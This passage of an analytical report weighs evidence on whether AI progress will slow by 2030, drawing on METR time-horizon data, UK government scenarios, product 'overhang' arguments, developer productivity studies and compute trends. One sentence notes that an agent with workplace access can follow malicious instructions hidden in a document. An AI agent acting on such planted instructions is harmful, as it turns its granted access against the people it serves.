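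The comparison is inexact because the latest results come from a different test than GPT-5's. METR had warned that its older tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the November update, which added much longer tasks.

METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that if these estimates were all wrong by as much as individual people differ in speed, time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour result could be anything from about 17 to 92 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time matters more for the slowed case, in which each doubling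 should take about nine months by late 2026. The measured pace is more than twice as fast.

The evidence so far is strongly against a stall or slowdown in software since 2025, but it does not settle the question for the other rows of the table. Software is among the easiest kinds of work to check automatically, so people who doubt that reinforcement learning carries over to other kinds of work would expect progress to last longest there.

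### Slowdowns that start after 2028

The Government Office for Science published its scenarios in June 2026, after models had passed the OECD's figure for stalled progress. In its two slow scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress weakens only after 2028. The reasons in Slow Burn are mostly technical: current model designs reach their limits, compute runs short, and developers lack enough good data on many kinds of specialised work. In Open Frontier, geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes compute scarce, which could slow progress even if all the technical arguments for a slowdown were wrong.

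The AI systems of 2030 are almost identical in the two scenarios. In both, they outperform experts in verifiable fields such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and write nearly all code. On well-defined tasks, they are about as good as a competent human assistant, but they do not retain new skills well. They speed up AI research without fully automating it, and skilled people are still better at producing new insights and completing open-ended tasks.

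Both scenarios also include a market correction in 2028. In Slow Burn, it reduces credit and business investment and many start-ups collapse, but the large technology companies survive and the UK avoids a recession. In Open Frontier, businesses switch to cheaper open-weight models that are good enough for most purposes, so the value of the leading AI companies falls and sets off the wider correction. Investors could therefore pull back even if the best models kept improving, because customers might no longer pay much extra for them.

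The Office expects developers in Slow Burn to look for new designs that depend less on scale. If they found one, rapid progress could return after 2030 and surprise institutions that had got used to a slower pace. In this scenario, the slowdown reflects a limit of current methods rather than of AI in general.

### What a believer in a slowdown can still maintain

It is no longer plausible that progress on checkable work stalled in 2025, but progress could still slow later. Hobbs and colleagues allowed for this when they wrote that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. Events in 2026 cannot disprove a slowdown that begins in 2028, which makes the prediction hard to test. Anyone who makes it should therefore explain why the limits will take effect then, given that similar warnings in 2025 proved premature.

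Someone who expects a slowdown can also argue that progress is already slow on work that is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are weak at such tasks, but they do not measure how quickly models are improving.

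Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents could complete the company's own research tasks with 80% success only if the tasks were no longer than about 12 minutes. He also found that this length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than expected from benchmark trends. This record covers only four months at one company, and the estimate is still rising. If the slower growth continued through 2027, it would be much better evidence for a slowdown than the reception of GPT-5 was.

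The lack of continual learning also remains a serious argument for a slowdown, because better scores on self-contained tasks do not show that an AI system can learn a job over several months. The financial argument remains serious too, since a fall in investment could slow progress even if training methods could still produce large gains.

But a slowdown would no longer keep AI close to its 2025 level. If progress in software continues for even a few more months, models will pass the task length that Hobbs and colleagues gave for 2030 under slowed progress. A slowdown after 2028 would then start from well above that length.

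## The view that products can draw more from existing models

One argument is that better products could bring large gains even if new models stopped improving, because current products do not use everything the best models can do. People in the industry call this unused capability a "capability overhang". It builds up because AI companies release new models every few months, while people need much longer to find out what each model can do, rebuild software around it and change how they work. In June 2026, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, argued that breakthroughs were arriving faster than institutions and workflows could absorb them, according to Microsoft's account of his talk. If progress stalled, the unused capability would remain, and product developers would have time to catch up.

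Some people think that products would take years to catch up with existing models, and that this would change a great deal. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, told Knowledge at Wharton that even if AI development stopped today, there would still be ten years of disruption. In *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), the appliedAI Institute, a German research group, puts the chance of a plateau in the next three years at only 5%, but expects existing AI to transform much office work even if one occurs. During a plateau, it expects better integration, more fine-tuning for particular fields and lower costs, though long tasks with little supervision would remain difficult.

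### What people mean by unused capability

In January 2026, OpenAI published two definitions of capability overhang. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares what AI tools can do with how typical users use them, while *AI for self empowerment* (2026) compares what AI systems can do with the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. There is a gap in use if the owner of the plumbing firm never switches on the Monday invoice check, and a gap in value if the owner switches it on but still has to read every letter.

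OpenAI measured only the gap in use. Among subscribers on the same paid plan, users at the 95th percentile had the model generate seven times as much reasoning text as the median user did. Among people who actively used ChatGPT through their employer's subscription, 19% had never tried its data analysis tool.

These figures show that people use the same product very differently, but not how much more most of them could get from it. Someone who mainly wants help with emails may have no data to analyse. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI treated heavy use of reasoning as a sign of productivity, and that more use would primarily benefit OpenAI. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), thinks talk of a gap is a way to avoid admitting that the product has no clear market.

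When people who build AI products say that models have unused abilities, they often mean that products lag behind the models. In *Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team wrote that the model always seems to be outpacing what any product can offer, which he called "product overhang". OpenAI's Fidji Simo, in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, predicted that the leading AI company would be the one that turned research into useful products. In this sense, even expert users cannot use some of a model's abilities because nobody has built a product that brings them out. This meaning is the closest to the Government Office for Science's claim.

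The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, made a broader argument about "unhobbling" models, which he thought had strong raw abilities but were held back in obvious ways. They had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer, and usually had to answer without thinking first. His remedies included scaffolds, tools and longer inputs, but also more post-training. He cited METR tests in which the success rate on a set of agent tasks rose from 5% for the base GPT-4 model to 20% for the version OpenAI released, and later to nearly 40%. Post-training contributed to both increases, so they do not show how much product improvements alone could have raised the success rate.

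Hobbs and colleagues distinguished more sharply between training and product work. In their main stalled scenario, developers make AI easier to use and keep building applications, but none of the nine capability scores changes noticeably. In a more optimistic variant called "Simple AI Agents", agents get better at judging their own progress and can then do simple computer tasks reliably enough to be useful. The score for this kind of self-assessment rises from 2 to 3 on a scale where 5 is roughly human level, and the other eight scores stay the same. But the improvement comes from "devoted training efforts", so the variant is only partly an example of getting more from a fixed model.

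### What product work can add

The simplest improvement is to give the model the right information. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a clever employee who had arrived five minutes earlier and had not read any company documents. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes the work of choosing what a model sees so that it is most likely to behave as intended. Good context prevents mistakes caused by missing facts, but it can't make a model understand facts that are too difficult for it. In one of its own tests, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 all the code they needed to find a bug, and only Opus 4.7 found it.

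Tools let a model hand off work it does badly. For example, it can run a program to add up a column of invoices instead of estimating the total. But it still has to choose the right tool and use it properly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, doubted that AI would soon be able to do a small firm's taxes, which involves finding receipts on several websites and emailing people for missing invoices. One of his reasons was that developers had little training data on how people use computers, a shortage that giving a model a browser does not fix.

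Memory and retrieval help when the relevant information comes from earlier work. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's engineering posts, an agent playing Pokémon used notes to keep track of its goals and the places it had explored over thousands of steps. But Patel suggested that notes are a poor way to teach a skill. He compared using them this way to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. A scaffold can also lose facts when it shortens its notes. Patel found that Claude Code often undid improvements they had made together, because the summary left out the reasons for them.

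In a planning loop, the model writes a plan, carries out a step, looks at the result and revises the plan. In 2024, Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4 could think coherently for only a few hundred tokens (fragments of text), equivalent to a few minutes of human thought. He compared millions of tokens to months of human work, and thought that a model able to use them could do far more without being smarter at each step. A loop gives a model more time, but this helps only if the model can stay on track. Models at the time got stuck or lost track, which Aschenbrenner expected developers to fix with a little reinforcement learning.

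Several agents can also share a job. The lead agent gives each of the others a narrow question, and each may read tens of thousands of tokens but return a summary of only one or two thousand. This saves time and keeps irrelevant details away from the lead agent. It doesn't add knowledge that none of the agents has or can find, and a summary may leave out an important detail. If all the agents run on the same model, they may also make the same mistake.

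Light fine-tuning is useful when a task is easier to show with examples than to explain with instructions. In their slowed scenario, Hobbs and colleagues expected it to partly make up for the lack of continual learning, especially if it became easier to use. Patel is less optimistic because people notice many small things as they work, without anyone building a training exercise for each. His video editors learned what his audience liked this way. A fine-tuned model learns only from the examples someone has collected, and it needs new ones when the job changes.

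Access to workplace data and software can matter as much as any of these techniques. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar described Claude Tag, an agent that Anthropic put into its staff's chat channels. It can search past conversations, look up product data and respond to bug reports without being asked. It was responsible for 65% of the code changes that the product engineering team accepted. The agent ran on Anthropic's latest models, so this figure does not separate the benefit of access from the benefit of better models. Access also lets an agent do more damage when it makes a mistake or follows malicious instructions hidden in a document. Companies therefore have to limit agents' permissions, which may also prevent useful work.

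### Checking and retrying

Long tasks are difficult partly because small error rates compound. Suppose a task has 50 steps, an AI system gets each one right 98% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. The chance of finishing successfully is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%.

A checker that catches four in five errors and lets the system retry a failed step once would raise the chance of success over 50 steps to about 81%. The system gets 2% of steps wrong, so the checker catches errors on 1.6% of steps. The retry succeeds 98% of the time, which raises the success rate for each step from 98% to 99.568%. The system repeats fewer than one step per task on average, so most of the extra computation comes from the checks.

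This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. It also assumes that the checker never rejects correct work. The gain shrinks when either assumption fails or the checker catches fewer errors.

| Checking arrangement | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| No checker | 36% |
| Checker catches four errors in five | 81% |
| Same checker, but a retry after an error succeeds only half the time | 55% |
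| Checker catches only one error in five | 44% |
| Checker catches four errors in five but also rejects one correct step in ten | 73% |
| Checker catches every error and never rejects correct work | 98% |

Errors are often not independent. If a model lacks the information that a customer has 60 days to pay, it will probably make the same mistake on the second attempt. A checker running on the same model may miss the mistake for the same reason. Checking against a separate source of information, such as the customer's contract, can catch it. But errors do less damage in some real tasks than in the example, because the system can detect and correct an early mistake at a later step.

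Retrying can help even more when a model rarely succeeds but a correct answer is easy to recognise. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, and a perfect checker would always find it. A system that stopped at its first success would need about nine attempts on average.

A model with a 10% success rate might have a 10% chance on every task, or it might always solve one task in ten and never solve the others. In the second case, 20 attempts would still solve only 10% of the tasks. If half the tasks were impossible for the model and it had a 20% chance per attempt on the rest, 20 attempts would solve about 49%.

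A slightly unreliable checker also lets through many wrong answers here because most of the answers it checks are wrong. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in ten, and the system stops at the first answer it accepts. Within 20 attempts, the system returns a correct answer about 52% of the time and a wrong one about 47% of the time. Even with unlimited attempts, it would be right only about 53% of the time.

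Retrying therefore suits tasks such as repairing code that has good tests better than ones such as writing a strategy, where a convincing wrong answer may be hard to spot. Even for code, a good checker takes work. Wu told Willison that her team had spent more than six months learning to trust automated code review. People reviewed every change at first, then stopped reviewing changes to particular files once the automated reviewer was catching all the problems there. When a faulty change got through, the team added it to the reviewer's tests. Human owners still approve changes to the most important code.

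### Which slowdowns leave room for better products

A slowdown would be best for products if it came from a technical limit on training. If larger training runs brought little improvement, companies could use more of their chips, money and engineers to run existing models and build better software around them. In the Government Office for Science's Slow Burn scenario, price competition also keeps AI affordable, which would make products cheaper to run.

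A chip shortage would affect products as well as training, because many product improvements involve running a model more. Making 20 attempts at a task can use up to 20 times as much compute as making one, and using a team of agents also multiplies the compute needed. Aschenbrenner cited research on the board game Hex in which a system trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 16 times as much compute at run time to make up for it. OpenAI says that the usefulness of AI will scale directly with compute. By its figures, the typical subscriber would need about seven times as much compute to use ChatGPT's reasoning as heavily as a power user does.

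Some improvements, such as giving a model the right documents or connecting it to a firm's accounts, would continue during a compute shortage because they need little extra compute. Companies could also move chips from training to products, so a shortage that only stopped growth in compute would do less harm than one that made existing data centres unusable. But if a business switches to a weaker open-weight model to save compute, as many do in Open Frontier, some of its product work will only make up for the model's lower ability.

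A market crash would reduce the money for product work. Some of the start-ups that collapse in Slow Burn would probably have built specialised AI products, and some of their customers would postpone connecting AI to their own systems. The surviving developers could still plausibly concentrate more on products, as the Government Office for Science expects, since a company short of money has good reason to sell what it already has. But product developers would have only about two years between the 2028 correction and 2030, with smaller budgets for part of that time.

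Governments or the public could also cause a slowdown. A law limiting large training runs would still let companies improve products, and might even encourage them to. Widespread opposition to AI would be worse for products because hospitals, schools and businesses might refuse to give them much access or independence.

These causes can occur together. A technical limit is the most favourable case for products, but it would free resources for them only if investors stayed. If investors left because better models were no longer coming, it could quickly become one of the worst cases.

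### Whether the unused capability would run out

In a slowdown, each new model would still give product developers some unused capability to draw on, but in a complete stall they would have only what remained unused in existing models. They would probably make the easiest improvements first, and the remaining failures would increasingly occur because the model lacked the necessary abilities. Products are therefore much more likely to keep improving for a few years after a stall than indefinitely.

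New models currently add capability that products don't yet use, but they also make some existing product work unnecessary. According to *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, a set of notes on one of his talks, the next model typically wipes out scaffolding gains of 10–20%. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Shihipar writes that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Some of the old instructions had begun to hinder the models. For example, a model might receive instructions both to add no comments to its code and to document the code where appropriate. Older models still receive the full instructions because they need them.

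Gains from models and gains from scaffolds do not simply add up, because much of a scaffold makes up for weaknesses that later training removes. Today's rapid progress therefore probably hides some of the value of product work. If model progress stalled, a developer who raised a product's success rate by 10% could keep that gain and build on it. Product teams would also save the time they now spend adjusting their software to each new model. Anthropic, for example, began preparing Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before the release.

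Aschenbrenner expected much of the capability of existing models to go unused if progress stayed fast. Connecting a limited model to a workplace takes a lot of tedious work, and he thought companies might not finish it before much better models arrived that could use ordinary office software like a remote employee. A slowdown would give companies more reason to finish because their model would not be out of date so soon.

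The most direct disagreement about the effects of a stall is between Patel and two Anthropic researchers he interviewed in 2025, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. Douglas said current algorithms could automate white-collar work with enough of the right data, according to Fortune (2025). Bricken expected this to happen within five years even if progress stalled completely. Patel thought less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped. He had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast and found that models did short language tasks only moderately well and did not improve with practice.

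They agree that AI could automate many separate tasks. They disagree about whether developers can cover a whole job by collecting data on each task and training models on it, or whether the worker has to learn on the job. Douglas and Bricken also allow for much more training than the Government Office for Science does. Training a general-purpose model on data from hundreds of occupations would be a frontier training run, not productisation. Their argument therefore mainly concerns a stall in algorithms and gives only limited support to the idea that fixed models could automate most office work.

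If frontier progress stalled in 2027, developers would also be starting from much better models than those of 2025. These models can already plan, use tools and correct some of their own mistakes, so adding instructions and planning loops would probably help less than it once did. Access to private data, good checks and permission to act would matter more, because further general training cannot provide the terms a particular customer agreed to or access to the firm's accounts.

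## The view that reliability and slow adoption limit what products add

People and organisations have to provide private data, good checks and permission to act, which can take years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, based their account of AI's future on this delay in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades, even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they told readers who had come round to their view after the disappointing launch of GPT-5 that they might have misunderstood it.

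### Why products and adoption lag behind models

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing new methods, such as large language models, from innovation, which means building products with them. Adoption comes next, when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and firms, habits and sometimes laws change to suit the technology. Productisation is innovation in this sense, so the second half of the UK finding covers only part of the path from a better model to useful output.

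Product development is slow where mistakes can cause harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but that took more than two decades because developers could expand driving only as far as safety allowed at each stage. Development is also slow for office work, though less so, because employees keep much of what they know in their heads and firms may refuse to share private data with AI companies. Developers may therefore have to repeat the learning process in each industry, or even in each firm.

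Customers also have reasons to wait. The health software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in Epic's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing its predictions had relied partly on doctors' suspicions. The tool was not a general-purpose model, and its failure doesn't show how often current models go wrong. But hospitals that remember it will want more evidence before they trust the next product.

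Even a product that works may speed up a part of a job that was not causing the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that earlier technologies had already delivered much of the available productivity gain, and that the remaining delays often come from regulation or other outside constraints. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though keeping it has obvious drawbacks.

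### Why unpredictable failures need a human checker

Suppose an agent gets 70% of a firm's invoices right. If it always succeeds on the same kinds of invoice, staff can leave those to the agent and do the other 30% by hand, but if any invoice might be wrong, they have to check them all. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers, said that none of the agent benchmarks his team had looked into separates these two cases, which both count as 70% accuracy.

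Checking limits how much time the firm can save. Suppose that a check takes a fifth as long as doing the job by hand, that it catches every error, and that staff redo each failed job themselves. With a 30% failure rate, they spend 20% of the original time on checks and 30% on repairs, so they can do twice as much work. In general, the number of jobs they finish per hour rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (c + f)

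where c is the time a check takes, as a share of the time the job takes by hand, and f is the failure rate.

| Failure rate | Gain if a check takes 20% of the time | Gain if a check takes 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.0 times | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 3.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 1% | 4.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 0%, but staff still check | 5.0 times | 2.0 times |

While people keep checking an agent's work, each further gain in reliability saves them less time. The big saving comes when they stop checking. At a 1% failure rate, staff who stopped would save nearly all of their time, but one job in a hundred would go out with a mistake. A plumbing firm might accept that error rate for payment reminders, but a hospital could not accept it for drug doses.

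Narayanan's team tried to measure whether agents are getting closer to that point. They combined 10 to 12 measures of reliability, including whether an agent gives the same result each time, works despite small changes in its surroundings, detects its own failures, and avoids irreversible damage. Across models that three leading companies released over about 24 months, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The team used just two benchmarks, and the talk took place in July 2026, before the current models came out. Still, the result helps explain why firms hesitate to let agents work alone even when benchmark scores are high.

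Narayanan and Kapoor oppose having people approve every action. They think this destroys most of the benefit of automation, so the person either approves actions without checking them or loses out to a competitor with looser controls. They prefer audits, monitoring, narrow permissions, reversible actions, and agents that ask for help when unsure. These measures reduce c in the formula, and most are product features that developers could keep improving around a fixed model.

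But a firm may need a person for reasons other than accuracy. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something engineers can answer for. AI has sped up the writing, which Narayanan guesses was about a third of the work. If the other two-thirds take as long as before, even instant coding would make engineers only 1.5 times as productive. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models alone cannot remove the rest of the work, because someone must remain accountable to customers and the law. Software companies have begun to test this claim.

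### A company that doubled its code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) per engineer within a year. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

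AI may have caused only part of this increase. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and accounted for other changes each month by comparing them with coworkers whose AI use had not changed. They estimated that adopting AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once, so the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI, and they put the total effect between 1.5 and 2.09 times. The study did not randomly assign developers to use AI, and other statistical methods gave smaller estimates of the effect of adoption.

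Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by only about 12%, and most of the gain came as they used it more. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. However, this may be simply because productive people use AI more. The gain was 44% in newer code, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in projects from before 2022.

Developers who used AI did not pull further ahead of those who didn't after any of the three major model releases in the period. This is weak evidence that practice with existing tools matters as much as new models, which would support the second half of the UK finding. The evidence is weak because few developers were still working without AI by then, and because the method cannot detect improvements that reached everyone in the same month.

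The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the company was not simply splitting its work into smaller pieces. But reviewers struggled to keep up, as the number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%.

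So the company reduced the human part of delivery within a year, which counts against the idea that only the writing of code can shrink. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. But He and colleagues could not see security flaws, service failures or code that will be hard to maintain, and these could take longer to appear. They also consider the company close to a best case because it had many new projects and did not limit spending on AI tools.

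### From more code to more software

More pull requests are useful only if they lead to software that people want. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the gains through later stages of software development, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. They repeated the test with coding tools that do not use AI, to check that the results were not just due to bursts of enthusiasm.

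The table gives estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
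| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model, in which human work at later stages limits the benefit of faster coding. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for people's time. For a single stage where the two count equally, their kind of model gives an output of

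(½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are just for illustration, but they show why product developers may now gain more by helping with review and release than by making coding agents faster still.

Counting releases can miss increases in output, because a team that publishes a new version every month may keep to that schedule and put more into each one. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's App Store but hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen on any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people need time to find them, and the data are not enough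 to tell which. Some of the benefit may also be in software that companies write for their own use, which the marketplaces exclude.

### Trials of AI with programmers

Randomised trials can show more clearly whether AI causes a gain, but they are hard to keep up to date. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combined three company experiments covering 4,867 developers. Developers randomly given an early code-completion tool completed 26% more tasks. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. That trial tested tools that few programmers would choose now, though people still cite its result as evidence that AI does not help programmers.

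METR (2026) published results from a second trial in February. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that recent models speed up developers materially. The trial cannot show by how much, and METR is redesigning it.

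### How widely and deeply firms use AI

Programmers use AI far more than most workers do. In a 2026 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, more than 70% of developers said they used AI every day. But how much they rely on it varies widely. At one company, AI had written about 90% of pull requests by April 2026, according to the company's own labels. METR put Claude Code's share of commits across GitHub at about 4% in February.

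AI use in the wider economy is growing quickly but remains limited. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most American firms either did not use AI or did not use it very intensively. They judged its effect on national productivity to be small so far, and thought the recent rise in productivity growth probably had causes that predated generative AI.

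The Harvard economist Jason Furman, a former White House adviser, told the Chinese outlet Yicai that most firms have not yet used AI on a large scale (Feng, 2026, *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?*). He said some have become less productive for now because they are paying staff to work out how to use it. He thought perhaps 10% have worked it out and gained a lot. These are his impressions rather than survey results, but they fit what He and colleagues saw among individual developers, where a minority of heavy users made most of the gains.

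Furman estimated that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to American productivity since the end of 2019. Productivity grew about 2.1% a year over that time, or roughly 14% altogether, so AI's share would be very small. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same outlet that he saw no AI miracle in the figures.

By November, Furman still thought the signs of higher productivity were "debatable and not large" (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, 2026). He also estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Those figures measure the effect of spending and exclude any benefit from using AI, so they cannot show whether AI products are useful.

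### What electricity did for factories

Weak national figures are normal a few years after a new technology arrives. Before electricity, a large steam engine drove all the machines in a factory through belts and gears. Owners gained little when they replaced the steam engine with electric power and changed nothing else. The large gains came when they rearranged their factories around production lines, which they could do because electricity can go anywhere in a building. They also had to hire and train workers differently and give them more freedom.

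The economic historian Paul David, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor use, found that the benefits of electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, places the turning point after 1914–17. If AI followed the same timetable from the release of ChatGPT, its adoption in 2030 would be at about the stage that factory electrification had reached in 1890.

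AI may not take as long. A firm can install software without rebuilding its premises, and the company that He and colleagues studied reorganised its code review in months. But its developers wanted AI, had as much of it as they could use, and worked in a field with few legal restrictions. Most firms will probably adapt more slowly than that company but faster than factories did to electricity.

The history also gives some support to the UK finding. Factory owners kept finding better ways to use electricity for decades after the basic invention, and a stall in AI models would leave firms with a similar backlog of useful changes to make. Furman told Yicai that people use only a small part of what existing models can do, and that he would be optimistic about productivity even if the models never improved again. But if firms need decades to work through the backlog, much of the gain will come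 after 2030.

### Replies to the normal-technology view

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. The group's members also wrote *AI 2027*, which forecasts accelerating progress. People who agree with them often point out that AI has spread faster than earlier technologies. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while 20% had adopted personal computers within three years.

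Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a free chatbot is much easier than buying a computer, and that the same research put AI's share of working hours in August 2024 at only 0.5–3.5%. They are right that the number of users is a poor measure of how much people use AI. But the figures are more than two years old, and a better product can change habits quickly. They report in their guide that nearly a year after ChatGPT's reasoning models came out, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. Use rose sharply when OpenAI made GPT-5 choose the right model automatically. What looked like slow human adaptation was partly a barrier in the product, which OpenAI removed without users having to learn anything.

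Another reply is that agents can do some of the integration themselves. An agent can write the software that links a plumbing firm's accounts to its email, move old records into a new format and test the result, work that once required a specialist. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, accept that agents can now work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck. This should make integration cheaper, especially for small firms that could not afford a consultant. Someone must still give the agent permission to see the bank feed and settle who pays if it sends a threatening letter to the wrong customer. Agents may also struggle with old systems that nobody has documented, as the small gains in older code suggest.

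The most important reply is that output can grow slowly while system capability, which the UK finding is about, keeps rising. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect capabilities to rise and dispute only how soon people will benefit, so the Government Office for Science could be right about 2030 even if most firms saw little change.

An AI system that can work for days without help may still have a supervisor because it sometimes fails without warning. If developers can make systems more reliable only by training better models, those supervisors would remain while frontier progress stalled. But if better software around the model is enough, firms could still give existing systems more independence.

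Slow adoption also offers little protection against criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for an organisation to change how it works. An attacker often loses little when an attempt fails, so an unreliable system may be useful for an attack long before a hospital or bank would trust it with ordinary work.

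## Whether money, chips, power and data can keep growing

Slow adoption could eventually hold back AI development, because income from customers has to cover the cost of training. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The largest training run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 calculations.

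Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* tested fourfold annual growth in training compute against four possible limits: electricity, chip manufacturing, data, and unavoidable delays in the training calculations. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 calculations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times as many as Grok 4 needed. Fourfold annual growth from Grok 4's level would reach that size in a little over four years, so the estimate is still on schedule. But companies publish little about the compute behind their newest models, so outsiders cannot confirm that training runs have kept growing at that pace.

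### The cost of fourfold growth

Compute that grows fourfold a year grows 256-fold in four years. The cost rises more slowly because chips improve. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar has grown about 1.3 times a year, or 2.9 times over four years, so a developer would pay about 90 times as much. The recorded cost of training frontier models has grown more slowly still, by about 2.5 times a year, or 39 times over four years. At these two rates, a developer that spent $300 million on compute for one model would spend between $12 billion and $27 billion on its successor four years later.

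Developers have also trained models for longer, which has supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to stop lengthening around 2027, when they would reach about nine months. Beyond that length, a developer would usually do better to start later with newer chips and methods.

Spending has kept growing so far. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

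### Chips

The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than that. The computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The leading companies can outpace the supply only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

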